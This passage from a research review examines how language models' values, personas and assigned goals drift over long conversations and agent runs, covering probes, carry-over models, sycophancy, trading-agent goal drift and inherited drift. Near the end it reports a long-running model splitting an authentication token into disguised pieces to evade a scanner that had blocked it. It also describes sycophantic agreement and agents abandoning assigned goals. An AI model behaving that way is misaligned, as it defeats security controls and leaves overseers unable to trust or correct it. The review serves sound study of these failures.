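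Adding examples can also interfere with the measurement. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) used probes to decode graphs (networks of linked points) from models' activations. Probes fitted on prompts with examples failed on prompts without them, and they did worse as the difference in the number of examples between fitting and testing grew. Most of the shift in activations was nearly perpendicular to the directions that encoded the graph. A frozen honesty probe could fail for the same reason, although this task did not involve values.

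Bigelow and colleagues found a hint that the steering direction for a persona changes as examples are added to the prompt. In an exploratory test, they recomputed the direction with different numbers of examples. Its similarity to the original direction dropped suddenly after the first example. The new directions also steered less effectively when scaled to the same length, and the team could not explain why. If a persona's direction depends on the number of examples, projecting onto a single direction can't track the persona from the first example to the last.

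In Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day prompt, the factuality and ethics margins reversed over two examples, which is the closest these studies come to measuring a value direction example by example. None of them extends the measurement to 50 or 100 examples. That would require a direction for honesty or harm, fitted with various numbers of examples in the prompt, and a second set of prompts with equally long but harmless examples. If the projection rose steadily while the behaviour followed an S-shaped curve, evidence would be building up inside the model much as the formula predicts. If the projection jumped after one or two examples and then stayed level while the behaviour kept changing, it would be measuring something other than that evidence.

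## Whether drift grows, levels off or follows the latest message

In Temkit's test, 50 earlier judgments moved a model no further than five did, while in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, evidence keeps adding up. A long conversation may resemble either case, depending on how much drift carries over from one turn to the next.

### A rule for carry-over

A simple rule makes the possibilities easier to compare:

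dₜ₊₁ = a · dₜ + u

Here dₜ is the drift at turn t, a is the share of it that carries over, and u is the push from the next turn. The rule is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that a language model follows it. Suppose drift starts at zero, and the push is 1 for ten turns and 0 after that.

| Turn | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.75 | 3 |
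| 10 | 1 | 2.00 | 10 |
| 11 (no push) | 0 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 12 (no push) | 0 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 15 (no push) | 0 | 0.06 | 10 |

Suppose each message adds a push u to the drift, and a fraction a of the existing drift carries over to the next turn. If a is 0, drift depends only on the latest message and disappears as soon as the push stops. If a is between 0 and 1, a constant push brings drift towards u / (1 − a), the level at which the amount that fades each turn equals the new push. For example, if u is 1 and a is 0.5, drift approaches 2. If a is 1, drift grows without limit while the push continues, then stays where it is until something pushes the other way.

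Growth alone doesn't show that a is 1. If a user pushes harder every turn, with pushes of 1, 2 and 3, drift grows steadily even if nothing carries over. The turns after the user stops pushing are more informative, because the three cases then behave differently. Lu and colleagues found that the latest message predicts a reply's position better than it predicts the change from the previous reply. This suggests a low a, but their users never stopped pushing.

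The rule also doesn't cover drift that fades and then returns when the user mentions an earlier subject, as in the bereavement example.

### Levels under steady pressure

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested the common view that drift keeps growing as a conversation gets longer. At every turn, they gave a test model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, the same history. They then compared the probabilities that the two models assigned to each possible next token, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

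D = Σ_y q(y) · log [q(y) / p(y)]

Here q(y) is the test model's probability for token y, and p(y) is the reference model's. D is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. If the test model gives two possible tokens 80% and 20%, and the reference model gives each 50%, D is 0.19.

In one task, the models rewrote a passage for eight turns. They had to write exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while the user kept asking for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. In the other task, the models played customers with fixed goals, such as exchanging a keyboard or booking a flight. In both tasks, D fluctuated around a level that differed between models, rather than continuing to rise.

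The team then fitted a line to the changes in D from turn to turn:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = c + b · Dₜ

Moving Dₜ to the right-hand side gives the carry-over rule, with a = 1 + b.

| Model | Reminders of the goal | Fitted b | Implied a | Estimated level of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.957 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.250 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.049 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.007 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
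| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.432 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.444 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slopes as a restoring force that pulls D back towards a stable level. But a slope of −1 means a is 0, so D at one turn doesn't help predict D at the next, and three of the six fits have slopes very close to −1. The last fit is odd, because an a of −1.44 would make D swing further from its level every turn. The estimates are probably imprecise, because an eight-turn conversation has only seven changes. A regression on such a short series also tends to give a negative slope even when nothing pulls the series back.

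It's also unclear how much of D is drift. Two different models word their replies differently from the first turn, so a steady D of 15 could mostly reflect that difference. And because both models read the same history, D leaves out any drift they share. If a conversation made Llama and GPT-4.1 equally informal, D might not change.

*ContextEcho* avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. The team copied the context of a real coding session at 12 points and asked each copy unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best. The session itself continued undisturbed. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how well they kept the Assistant's usual manner, which includes disclaiming personal preferences. The measure of drift is

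gap = score after filler text − score after the real session

The session had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. Of the 23 models, 17 had an average gap of at least 0.30. Among the 22 that the team tested at all 12 points, the gap ranged from −0.15 to +0.83, and neither the developer nor the use of reasoning predicted its size.

The drift appeared early and then stopped growing. In a larger test of Claude Sonnet 5 on 57 sessions, it was already present a tenth of the way through and declined slightly afterwards. Most snapshots kept a fixed window of about 30,000 characters, so late snapshots weren't longer than early ones, but the pattern was the same with full histories. In the main session, some models drifted almost immediately and others after tens of steps.

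An a of 1 can't explain a gap that stays flat for thousands of steps, unless the push also stops early. If an a of 0 means that only the latest message matters, it doesn't fit either, because the same question got different answers after different histories. A carry-over of 0.9 would fit the timing, since drift would reach 90% of its final level after 22 turns. But the team found that shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had comparable effects, which looks more like a response to the kind of text in the context than a running total of what happened in the session.

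The size of the effect is much less certain than its shape. On the 57 sessions, the main judge's scores showed an average gap of only 0.165 points. Across judges from five model families, the average gap was positive for some and negative for others, though the judges agreed on which models drifted more. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, while GPT-6 had almost none.

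### Two models talking to each other

When two models talk to each other, each responds to the other's latest reply, so the pressure comes from the conversation itself. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* studied this in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, including some debates between copies of the same model. The team converted each reply into a text embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so that the remaining differences would reflect the model more than the subject.

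Each debate was between copies of the same model. Debates from different models began in a similar region and moved apart over the turns, each towards a region typical of its model. The results were much the same when the models had neutral roles instead of opposing ones, and when the team repeated some debates with other random seeds. The team calls these regions attractor-like, by analogy with states that a physical system settles into from many starting points.

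Under the carry-over rule, conversations that start at the same value can end up at different ones. Suppose a, the fraction carried over each turn, is 0.8 for two models, but one model's habits add 0.5 per turn and the other's subtract 0.3. Conversations between copies of the first model would approach 2.5, and conversations between copies of the second would approach −1.5, even if both started at zero.

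The team's score for how separate the regions are is weaker evidence than it seems. It divides the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own final replies. The team treats any score above 1 as separation, and all the models passed. But the average squared distance between two models' replies equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres, so the score can't fall below 1. Two models with the same centre and equal spreads would score 2, and four of the eight scores were below that. The repeated debates are better evidence that the end states recur.

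Twenty turns are also too few to show that a conversation would stay in its end state. A stricter test would be to push the conversation out of that state and check whether it returns.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* cites Anthropic's 2025 report that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy through mutual gratitude to symbolic exchanges, a pattern Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". One proposed explanation is that each copy replies in a slightly stronger version of the other's tone. If each reply exaggerated a tendency by 10%, the tendency would be almost seven times as strong after 20 turns. This corresponds to a value of *a* above 1 in the rule, and growth would continue until something limited it, such as a lack of stronger words.

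When two different models debated, they drifted by different amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5's partners drifted towards its style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano drifted easily towards its partners. How much a model drifts therefore depends on its partner as well as on the model itself.

### Removing or countering the pressure

Reminders are one way to test whether drift persists. In the customer task, Dongre and colleagues restated the user's goal at turns 4 and 7. Average divergence fell by 6 to 12%, and a judge's ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. Drift sometimes resumed later, and the fitted level for Llama 3.1 70B got worse, rising from 14.8 to 15.7.

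*ContextEcho* reports a much larger recovery. A single exchange of about 78 tokens raised scores to near the maximum in almost every model, and the effect didn't noticeably fade over the periods tested. But in that exchange the model was told that it had no aesthetic preferences, and it was then asked about its preferences, so it could score well by following the instruction, however much it had drifted. Scores also rose in models that had barely drifted. On separate tests of output format, an exchange with the same structure that didn't mention the persona worked equally well.

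Compaction, in which the software replaces older text with a summary when a coding session gets too long, is closer to removing the pressure. If drift depended on the total amount of earlier text, it should fall at that point. Over 169 compactions, the average change was −0.03 points, which the team had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful change. However, the summary describes the same session, so it still contains the kind of text that seems to cause the drift.

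Testing the effect of length requires text that exerts no social pressure. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.2, in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They measured inappropriate agreement, which is failing to challenge a user's claim that needs correcting. They placed the same 3,298 messages, each containing such a claim, after different contexts.

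| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens of maths, science and coding questions | −1.45 |
| 32,000 tokens of conversation with personal content | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| Profile, then 32,000 tokens of maths, science and coding questions | +2.42 |
| Profile, then 32,000 tokens of the user's conversations | +3.53 |

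A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the message, made all 14 models agree more. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profile had a far larger effect than 32,000 tokens of conversation, and a long context didn't make the models more agreeable by itself.

The fourth row shows how much of the profile's effect remained after 32,000 tokens of unrelated technical questions. Agreement was 3.87 points higher than with the technical questions alone, so just over half of the original effect remained. With a = 0.5, only about a thousandth would remain after ten turns. If the technical questions took up 50 turns, a would have to be about 0.99 to leave half of the effect.

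With a value of *a* that high, steady pressure would eventually produce 100 times as much drift as a single push. Yet a long conversation with personal content had less effect than a one-paragraph profile, which is hard to explain if each turn simply adds to the drift. A better explanation is that the model attends to the profile when it becomes relevant, and does so less reliably when a lot of text lies in between. The profile may also have had more influence because it was in the system prompt, which models learn to prioritize.

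### Fading attention to early instructions

An older explanation for drift, which Li, Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that a model's attention to its initial instructions gradually weakens. They had found that LLaMA-2-70B, an early chat model, moved significantly away from its assigned persona within eight rounds of conversation with a copy of itself.

Attention weights for each token add up to 1, so later text can reduce the share that goes to the instructions. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 200-token system prompt would get half of it in a 400-token context and 1% in a 20,000-token context. Real models don't spread attention evenly, and a model can learn to keep attending to its instructions, so the share may fall much more slowly.

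Fading attention can explain why the user profile had less effect when it was further back in the context. In that experiment, the fading made the models less sycophantic, because the early text was causing the sycophancy. Fading attention can't explain the movement that Lu and colleagues measured, because the models they tested had no system prompt. Training had put the Assistant's character into the weights, which don't change during a conversation. The conversation itself must therefore have caused some of the movement.

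### Imitation of earlier replies

A model's own replies are part of the conversation and can act as examples of how the Assistant speaks, so one unusual reply makes another more likely. This explanation fits both the delusional chats that Mehta and colleagues analysed and the results of Beckmann and Butlin's edits to a model's stored replies.

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, looked for the same effect in 207,443 chatbot replies from 19 people who reported psychological harm. These chats appear to come from the collection that Mehta and colleagues used, so the two analyses aren't independent. The table gives odds ratios, which show how much each factor multiplies the odds that the next reply is undesirable.

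| Predictor | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier content that was undesirable | 4.73 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| User's last message was undesirable | 2.70 | 1.75 to 4.18 |
| Length of the conversation so far | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.17 |

Length had no detectable effect once the analysis included the conversation's content. The share's importance also suggests that drift need not grow with time, because a share can stay at 30% for hundreds of turns.

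Johnson and Huo argue that the order of these odds ratios rules out several other explanations, including a tendency to stay on the same topic, but a persistent topic could produce the same order. The share of undesirable content over a whole conversation indicates its topic better than the last message does. The odds ratios also depend on the units of each predictor, and a change from no undesirable content to only undesirable content is a much bigger step than one undesirable message.

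### The tipping-point formula

Johnson and Huo, physicists at George Washington University, designed that analysis to test a mathematical account of how models switch from good to bad output. They first derived the account for a single attention head in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025). *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) gives a fuller version.

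The account represents each piece of text as a vector. B is the average vector for desirable phrases, such as "The Earth is round", and D is the average for undesirable ones, such as "The Earth is flat". The attention head combines the vectors of the text so far into a mixture, c, giving more weight to those with a larger dot product with the latest piece's vector. The next output is desirable if c · B is larger than c · D, and undesirable otherwise.

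Every desirable output adds another B to the mixture. One might expect this to make the next output safer, but it does the opposite if B · D is larger than B · B. The mixture then moves closer to the point where D wins. The number of desirable outputs before the switch is

n* = Σᵢ (Pᵢ · B − Pᵢ · D) exp(Pᵢ · B / T) / [(B · D − B · B) exp(B · B / T)]

rounded up to a whole number. Each Pᵢ is a piece of the earlier text, and T controls how sharply attention favours the largest dot products. The top of the fraction measures how strongly the earlier text favours B. The bottom measures how much of that advantage each new desirable output removes.

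The paper illustrates this with A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5), in the conversation A, C, C, A. With T = 1, the formula gives 0.14 if C is (0.2, 0.2), which leans towards D, so the switch comes after one desirable output. If C is (−0.2, −0.2), the formula gives 3.3, so the switch comes after four. In the second case, the lean towards D, c · D − c · B, changes as follows.

| Desirable outputs so far | Lean towards D | Next output |
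|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.056 | Desirable |
| 2 | −0.025 | Desirable |
| 3 | −0.005 | Desirable |
| 4 | +0.008 | Undesirable |

The lean changes less at each step and could never exceed 0.08, however many desirable outputs were added. But the output switches all at once, so a signal that is levelling off can still cross the point where behaviour changes. After the switch, undesirable outputs tend to continue if D · D is larger than D · B.

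The delayed switch occurs in this example only because D is longer than B. If the two vectors had the same length, B · D could not be larger than B · B, and a model that started with desirable output would continue with it. The prediction of a delayed switch therefore depends on the lengths of the averages as well as their directions.

Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extended the account to many layers. At each layer, every position keeps its own vector and adds a mixture of its own and earlier ones. After t layers, the total weight at each position has doubled t times, to 2ᵗ. If L is the part of that weight that comes from the original prompt A, the prompt's share is L / 2ᵗ, and the switch comes when

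L / 2ᵗ = B · (D − B) / [(A − B) · (B − D)]

With the vectors above, the right-hand side is 0.08 / 0.19, or 0.42. A prompt that favours desirable output can prevent the switch only while it makes up at least 42% of the mixture. This combines the two previous explanations, because the model's own outputs make up more of the mixture as the prompt's share falls.

Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six models with 124 to 410 million parameters, using three questions: whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. The formula correctly predicted whether undesirable output would come immediately or later in 16 of 18 cases. Always predicting an immediate switch would have been right in 13, so the formula's advantage comes from three cases. Adding a 12-billion-parameter model brought the total to 19 of 21.

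These tests don't support the broad claim in the title of Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*. The models were small by current standards and had no chat training, and the predictions were about when phrases would appear within one reply. The analysis of long chats used labels for the text, not vectors from the chatbots' activations. It therefore tested whether undesirable content makes further undesirable content more likely, which many other accounts also predict.

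### Why the studies disagree

The studies compare models with different things and put them under different kinds of pressure.

| Study | Drift measured against | Source of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Dongre and colleagues | GPT-4.1 with the same history | Conflicting style requests or a customer's task |
| *ContextEcho* | The same model after filler text | A recorded coding session |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | The same model without added context | A user profile or recorded conversation |
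| *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* | Other models' final replies | The other model's last reply |
| Salmani and Lewis | Safety of the model's first reply | A user who keeps pursuing a harmful request |

In Salmani and Lewis's test, the share of safe replies kept falling up to depth 101, whereas the gap after coding sessions had stopped growing. The two results could both be right for the same model, because the simulated user could adapt its pressure to take advantage of each unsafe reply, while the coding session was a recording that couldn't respond to the model's answers.

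Drift can also seem to level off because the measure has a maximum, such as 100 for a percentage or 3 for a gap on a 0-to-3 scale. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, for instance, the log-odds can keep rising at a constant rate while the probability, already close to 100%, hardly changes.

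## Whether the model acts on different values after long context

A model that states different values after a long conversation may still make the same choices. A stated value is what a model says it favours when asked, while a choice shows what it favours when a task forces a trade-off. After a long discussion of animal welfare, for example, a model might call eating meat wrong and still book a steakhouse for dinner, or it might book a vegan restaurant without changing its stated view. The falling rates of safe replies in Salmani and Lewis's conversations reflect choices, because the model either helps or refuses.

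A model can make a different choice after a long context even if its values haven't changed. It may have lost track of an instruction, it may be copying choices already in the text, or the text may contain an argument that bears on the question. If the model's priorities had changed, it would settle conflicts between values differently in a new situation, even when it hadn't lost track of its instructions and the text contained no earlier choice to copy and no argument about the case.

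### Stated beliefs and tool use

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured stated beliefs and choices in the same models. They asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context, and then asked the question again. In symbols, they compared

p(y | x, ∅) with p(y | x, c)

where y is the answer to question x, ∅ is an empty context and c is the context after the task. To measure choices, they replaced the answer y with an action, the tool that the model picked to complete a job. GPT-5-mini then judged which position the action implied.

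In two of the tasks, another model argued with the tested one. In debates, each model defended an assigned side. In the persuasion task, one model tried to convince the other over ten rounds. These tasks used 30 safety requests and 30 moral dilemmas. In the other two tasks, the model read up to 80,000 words of political writing, or did its own web research, before answering 51 political survey questions. The table gives the percentage of stated answers that changed, followed by the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion figures are for a persuader that relied on facts.

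| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
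| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

These shifts are large, but they don't measure how often models became less safe. The team chose safety requests that one model accepted and another refused, so a changed answer could mean that a model had become more cautious. Geng and colleagues note that Claude often refused such requests, which tended to persuade its partner that they were harmful.

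The two measures also rank the models' stability differently. After debates, DeepSeek changed far more of its stated answers than Claude did, but Claude changed far more of its actions, so a developer who only asked the models questions would have wrongly picked Claude as the steadier agent.

Geng and colleagues conclude that changes in stated belief are often reflected in behaviour. The overall percentages only weakly support this, because they don't show whether a model changed its answer and its action on the same question. If GPT-5's changes in stated belief and behaviour after debates were unrelated, both would still occur on about 22% of questions (0.547 × 0.406), so only a larger overlap would suggest a connection.

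Some of the actions may have changed only because the models choose inconsistently. After research, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated answers but 9.9% of its actions, almost the same share of actions as after reading. Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek also changed about as many actions after research as after reading, though they changed more of their stated answers after reading. Asking for each action twice in an empty context would show how many change without the long context.

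In persuasion tests of 2 to 10 rounds with GPT-5 and Claude, stated beliefs shifted early and then levelled off, while the share of changed actions kept growing with more rounds. A researcher who measures only stated beliefs could therefore conclude that drift has stopped when it is still increasing in the model's actions.

To find what caused the shifts after reading, Geng and colleagues removed up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to a survey topic. This didn't consistently reduce the shifts, so they attribute them more to the text's broader framing than to specific information. Their results for Grok 4 partly contradict this. On a smaller set of questions, reading only the 50 most relevant sentences from conservative texts changed 90% of its answers, as many as reading the full text did.

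### Trade-offs between two acceptable values

*Model vs. User* studied conflicts between values in which either side is reasonable. One set of scenarios pitted self-direction against security, and the other pitted universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power. Gemma 4 31B played a user who pushed for one of the two values over ten turns, while the researchers steered the assistant model towards the same value or the opposite one.

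They trained a linear probe on texts labelled with ten values and applied it to each reply. The measure was the difference between two standardised scores:

A = z(favoured value) − z(other value)

The favoured value is the one the assistant prefers by default, which was self-direction in one trade-off and universalism in the other. The probe is moderately accurate (AUROC 0.82 to 0.84), and the team didn't validate it against human judgments.

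The system prompt's strong initial effect faded most clearly in Qwen3 14B, when the prompt favoured self-direction and the user pushed for security. The model's score fell from 2.10 at the first turn to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second, and stayed in that range. Llama 3.1 70B declined more gradually, from 1.13 to 0.40, and Llama 3.1 8B didn't decline. All three models' scores stayed on the assistant's side, so an average over the conversation would have counted the prompt as a success in each case.

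Some value leanings can grow over a conversation instead of fading. When the researchers gave neither side a value to promote, Qwen's lean towards universalism grew by 0.97 over the conversation, while its lean towards self-direction weakened by 0.87.

The models' default leanings were hard to overcome. When the user and the assistant pushed for opposing values, the value the model already favoured prevailed in 39 of 48 comparisons, averaged over the ten turns. It made little difference which of them pushed for it.

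Prompting and activation steering differed most when both sides pushed for the value the model didn't favour. In the table, a positive change means the model moved back towards its favoured value between the first turn and the last. Coherence is a judge model's score out of 100.

| Model and target value | Change with system prompt | Change with activation steering | Coherence with system prompt | Coherence with activation steering |
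|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, power | +0.41 | −0.98 | 82.6 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, power | +1.15 | −0.13 | 92.7 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, power | +0.94 | −0.44 | 92.7 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3 14B, security | −0.09 | −0.06 | 78.5 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, security | +1.25 | −0.48 | 92.8 | 28.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, security | +0.89 | −0.14 | 92.9 | 79.3 |

With a system prompt, the models usually drifted back while still writing fluently. Activation steering prevented the drift but often damaged the text, and some conversations collapsed into repetition. The researchers conclude that stability and fluency trade off. The Llama models are a partial exception, since steering them towards power held without much damage, although steering them towards universalism made their replies less coherent.

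Activation steering lasts longer, perhaps partly because it is applied again at every new token, as activation capping is, while attention to a system prompt can fade.

These scores are closer to a measure of stated values than of choices. The team ran each finished reply back through the model without steering before applying the probe, so the score reflects how the model represents the reply more than the state that produced it. The team also didn't test the assistant on decisions where it would have to give up one value for the other.

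### Agents that drift from an assigned goal

An investment fund makes such decisions easy to score. In *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), models managed a simulated fund, and the system prompt told them either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies they invested in. News articles and emails then pressed for the other goal, without ever ordering the model to change. The team measured drift in the agent's purchases as

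drift = φ_b − φ_e

where φ_e is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal during the test, and φ_b is the share without pressure. If pressure reduced this share from 80% to 60%, the drift would be 0.2. The team counted negative values as zero.

With a simple instruction to maximise profits, four models had drift scores from 0.51 to 0.93. With a simple instruction to minimise emissions, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. A more forceful instruction to ignore the competing aim reduced drift significantly in every case.

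In a harder test, the agent pursued the opposite goal for a while, as a means to its real one, and then had to switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, including some in which the temporary phase took more than 90,000 tokens, but it sometimes kept stocks it should have sold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps.

Arike and colleagues then tested whether length alone caused the drift. They replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length and found much less drift. When they instead kept the user's messages and replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of random replies. They take this as suggestive evidence that agents copy patterns in their context. But an agent that copies random strings can't use its trading tools, so it gets a high drift score without favouring either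 goal.

The agents' stated goals largely matched their actions. At the end of the test that combined a goal switch with outside pressure, Sonnet never stated a misaligned goal, while GPT-4o mini did in most runs. The match doesn't show that the stated goals had guided the trades, because by then each agent's trades were in its context and it could have inferred the goal from them.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

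Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited Goal Drift* that newer models resist this pressure much better. With a forceful prompt, GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B showed almost no drift over 30 steps, while GPT-4o mini still drifted. The team then gave the newer models the history of a GPT-4o mini run that had gone wrong and had them continue it for ten steps, with the original goal still stated in the system prompt.

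Qwen and the standard version of Gemini generally moved further from the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so after a longer history that included a change of goal. So a model can resist direct pressure throughout a long test and still continue another agent's mistakes.

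Part of this inherited drift is a failure to undo earlier trades. Menon and colleagues scored the whole portfolio at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 · (S − M) / T

Here S is the amount invested in line with the system prompt's goal, M is the amount invested against it, and T is the total budget. Suppose an agent inherits 80 units of the wrong stocks and invests 20 new units correctly. Its score is 0.8, although every decision it made followed the goal. After the longer history, many models did roughly this, buying the right stocks with new money but not selling the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt explicitly told the agent to use its whole budget, including its current holdings.

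How often a model followed the system prompt when a user message openly contradicted it didn't predict how well the model resisted drift. Qwen followed the system prompt in this test more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it was among the most likely to inherit drift. Gemini nearly always followed the user. But when the team rewrote the system prompt halfway through a run, Gemini adopted the new goal immediately, while Qwen and the standard version of Claude kept pursuing the old one.

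The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, most of the newer models recovered from GPT-4o mini's history, with Qwen again the main exception. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue of patients is simpler than managing a portfolio.

### Assigned goals and trained values

The emergency-room test also shows that drifting from an assigned goal differs from losing a trained value. The system prompt told the agent to put insured patients first, and the pressure came from deaths and from messages asking it to treat the sickest first. An agent that followed its instructions would score zero drift, even if critically ill patients died waiting. An agent that drifted towards treating the sickest first could be acting on values from its training.

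An assigned goal is text in the context that an operator can replace with a sentence. The Assistant's trained values remain even if the model stops attending to the prompt. Arike and colleagues studied only goals given in prompts, for practical reasons, and they recommend testing whether the results extend to goals that models acquire in training.

Trained values can help cause goal drift. When Arike and colleagues designed their pressure messages, appeals to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty worked better than blunt demands. For example, an email about helping pension funds was more effective at turning an agent away from its emissions goal. The agent may have acted differently because it still had its trained values.

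### Self-reports and behaviour in longer use

*Best friends, not forever* (Venkit, Prabhakar and colleagues, July 2026) reports that AI companions' questionnaire answers disagreed with their turn-by-turn behaviour. A companion's answers could describe it as unchanged while it treated the user differently, which is another reason not to rely on a model's descriptions of itself. The disagreement doesn't show which, if either, matches a value direction in the model's activations.

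The design of *Stable Personas* (2026) can detect such disagreements. The tested model plays an assigned persona through 18 turns of neutral conversation. At turns 6, 12 and 18, it answers a questionnaire and other models rate the conversation so far. The neutral conversation makes it less likely that a persuasive partner caused any change.

A model can become less permissive over longer use. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) estimated how GPT-4.1 responded to vulnerable users over four weeks of repeated conversations. When users showed internal distress, the probability that the model would set boundaries, push back or refer them elsewhere rose by about 3.7 percentage points per week. The mix of user states didn't detectably change over that time. The study describes the changes as steady, but four weekly values are too few to distinguish a steady trend from one or two jumps very well.

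Drift can also be brief. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) found 455 drifting turns among 4,338 assistant turns in sessions with an AI care assistant. These came in 214 runs averaging about two turns each. Such short episodes fit a temporary lapse better than a lasting change in priorities. In five of the six session types, drift was rare at the start and most common in the later middle.

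A model can also treat users differently while applying the same priority throughout. *Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis* (2025) compared models with and without real users' conversation histories. According to MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, 38 people each talked to a chatbot for two weeks in a single context, averaging 90 queries, and the team tested five models. The models tended to be more agreeable with this context. Penn State reports that they mirrored users' political views more when they could infer those views accurately. A model that always tries to please would behave this way, because it can learn more about what pleases each user from a longer history.

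### Memory for instructions on long runs

The strongest support for forgetting as an explanation comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes the internal use of a model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training the model to remember them better kept it aligned for longer. This is useful evidence because the training targeted a suspected cause. But OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't describe a comparison that would separate better memory from other effects of the training.

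OpenAI reports at least one failure that forgetting can't explain. The model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them at runtime. It said in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner, so it hadn't forgotten the restriction.

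That looks more like the model prioritizing the task over the restriction. The long context may not have changed those priorities. The model might have put the task first from the beginning, and the long run might only have given it more chances to act on that. OpenAI notes that persistence gives models more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

### Forgetting, imitation, persuasion and changed priorities

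A model that forgets an assigned role should fall back on the character it learned in training. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) fits this prediction. It found that models played their assigned personas less faithfully as dialogues grew longer, and that in some dialogues the quality of their replies converged on that of a model without a persona. Such forgetting would make the model follow an operator's instructions less reliably but bring it closer to its default values.

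In the trading studies, imitation explains more of the drift than forgetting does. Filler text of the same length caused less drift than the original history, and some of the newer models identified the right goal but failed to pursue it. The inherited history also contained the news and emails that had influenced GPT-4o mini, so the history's effect may not come only from the earlier actions. Replacing those actions with correct ones while keeping the news and emails would separate imitation from delayed persuasion.

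Persuasion is the natural explanation for the shifts in Geng and colleagues' debates, but the models may also have been imitating themselves, because each had written arguments for its assigned side. Models that only read a text had no such arguments to imitate, and their shifts were smaller. However, the reading and debate tasks used different questions, which may also explain the difference. A model that changes its answer after a good argument may also be applying the same values to new information.

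None of these studies isolates a change in priorities or connects its results to the value directions measured in activations.

| Study | What it measured | Missing link to value activations |
|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Stated answers and tool choices | Activations before and after the shift |
| *Model vs. User* | Value scores from a probe on finished replies | A choice that changes along with the score |
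| Arike and colleagues | Trades and stated goals | Activations for the assigned goal and for trained values |
| Menon and colleagues | Portfolios and patient queues | Activations as a model takes over another agent's history |
| OpenAI | Conduct on long runs | Activations for a restriction before and after the memory training |

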